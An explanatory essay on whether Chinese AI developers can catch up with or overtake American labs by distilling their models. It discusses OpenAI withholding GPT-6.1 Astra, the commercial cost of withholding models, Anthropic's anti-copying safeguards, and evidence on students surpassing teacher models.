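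OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, and there is no sign that it wanted to prevent other developers from distilling the model. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when a model moves from internal testing to users. A company with such a standard could still internally use a model that it won't sell. Origo says OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra to train later models, but outsiders don't know whether it has done so, how much its staff use the model in research, or when they first had it.

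OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, on 17 November (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). If the successor is at least as capable as the cancelled model, the cancellation delayed public access to that level of capability by only 17 to 47 days, depending on the planned release date in October. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it is as capable, because OpenAI hasn't published comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

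Before the successor came out, followers could also learn from other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had by then passed GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's general index. One company's decision to withhold a model therefore probably did very little to slow a follower that depended on that company's models.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). So far, then, OpenAI has not kept this kind of capability to itself. Followers who can get around its access rules can use the model to help with their research as well as for distillation.

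#### Whether several developers stay level

A short lag can seem to guarantee that several countries or companies will have comparable AI. If every advance reaches rivals within months, no developer can keep a decisive advantage for long. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni predicts that there soon "won't be a gap at all".

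That conclusion depends on why the lag is short. Independent followers would stay close whatever the leaders did. Tied followers are close only because the leaders keep selling their best models, and the leaders could stop just when those models became most useful for research. In the example, the tied followers' development lag would then grow to fifteen months or more.

Several American companies might still be level with one another. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. These companies would be close even without Chinese copying, so it is hard for any one of them to keep the frontier private.

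#### The cost of withholding

Developers need revenue from their current models to pay for the next ones, and a company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes this pressure in July 2026. A typical task on Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2.75 with Claude Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, customers used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, to about 80% more than the American total. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter is a misleading sample, partly because most of Claude's users don't go through it.

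Companies could limit access and still keep some of their revenue by selling their best models only to selected customers, or only inside their own products, where they control what users can do. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects doubts that any leading developer will soon withdraw its API, which he considers a fundamental part of the business.

A company can keep its customers without selling its best model, as long as the model it sells is better than its rivals' released models. It can hold back each new model for about as long as its lead over its nearest competitor, whether that is three months or a year, without falling behind in the market. Competition therefore does least to discourage withholding when one developer is far ahead, which is also when withholding would do most to extend its lead.

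Competition from tied followers is even weaker. If all the leading American companies agreed to wait longer before releasing their models, the followers' new models would arrive later too. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would then lose some revenue, but that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers.

### Selling the models but blocking copying

With its October 2026 safeguards, Anthropic is trying to block copiers while still serving customers. If the safeguards work, the tied follower's measured lag in the example would rise from seven months to about thirteen. Unlike withholding a model, successful blocking should make a follower's dependence visible in published comparisons.

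Anthropic argues that democracies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Economist suggests that American companies may regret this approach, because Chinese developers who can't follow them will have to reach the frontier on their own. ByteDance has already accepted slower progress to become more self-sufficient. DeepSeek has responded to chip controls in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware, by adopting Huawei's chips and moving its software off Nvidia's platform.

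Blocking copying could make the leader lose its lead only if the follower's own research became faster than the leader's. Suppose the follower's own research runs at 40% of the leader's full speed, and being cut off makes it put more people and chips into research, which raises this to 80%. The follower still falls further behind while the leader stays at full speed. But if the leader later halves its speed for safety, the follower gains on it and could eventually overtake it, which it could not have done at 40%.

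Blocking distillation gives America a larger lead, and so more room to slow down safely, but it may also create a follower that no longer slows down when America does. Which effect is larger depends on how much the follower's own research would improve if distillation were blocked, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

The Chinese government doesn't seem to be forcing the change. On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory magazine, defended distillation as a legitimate technical practice. AI Under Heaven points out that this fits poorly with the party's goal of technological self-reliance, though officials may see copying as a temporary step towards it.

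### Whether a copier can overtake

According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, ByteDance's Zhang Yiming told staff that distillation mostly reproduces what Claude can already do, so it could help ByteDance close the gap but would hardly ever help it surpass the leader. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, expressed a similar worry in a July 2024 interview, saying that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

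AI Under Heaven compares this with the Soviet chip industry, as the historian Chris Miller describes it in *Chip War*. A Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Miller argues that this policy kept the Soviet Union in second place, because by the time its engineers had copied one chip, the Americans had designed a better one.

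The comparison fits a company that only copies, but Chinese AI developers also change what they copy and invent their own methods, as AI Under Heaven acknowledges. For example, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention makes models cheaper to run. Such inventions could help a follower overtake the leader, though ChinaTalk points out that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

Lambert gives an example of a student model overtaking its teacher. At one point, probably with version 3.5, Anthropic's flagship was the medium-sized Claude Sonnet, ahead of the larger Opus. Lambert attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus. He concludes that distillation doesn't prevent Chinese models from passing the American frontier, though he thinks this is unlikely and would depend a lot on release dates.

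Sonnet passing Opus is weaker evidence than it looks that a student can pass its teacher. Anthropic owned both models, so it had the teacher's weights and could add its newest research to the student. Sonnet may also have learned from versions of Opus that were better than the one on sale, in which case it passed the released Opus without passing its teacher. A Chinese developer that passed every released American model could likewise still be behind the models that American companies keep private.

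Reinforcement learning gives a student a clearer way to surpass its teacher. The student learns from its own attempts, so this stage is limited by the follower's supply of good problems and computing power rather than by the teacher's ability.

Several teacher models can also supply more correct solutions than any one of them. If two models each solve 70% of a set of problems and make their mistakes independently, together they solve 91%, and a follower that can check the answers can train on all those solutions. Real models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the gain would be smaller. But in their advisory, the American agencies accused DeepSeek of collecting outputs from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, which would give it a wider choice of solutions than any one of them could.

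A follower has already taken the lead on one public measure. NDTV reports that Kimi K3 topped the programming leaderboard run by Arena, a site that ranks models, within hours of its launch in July. No Chinese model had done that before. K3 was still four to five months behind the leaders on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tasks.

AI that does AI research could affect copiers more than any of this. AI Under Heaven argues that if a Chinese developer distilled an American system that could improve itself, China would never need to copy again. According to The Economist's article, some Chinese researchers expect the opposite, because they think such systems may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have built. A copied research model would also need chips to run its experiments, and the leader, with many times more chips, could run more copies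 of its own model.
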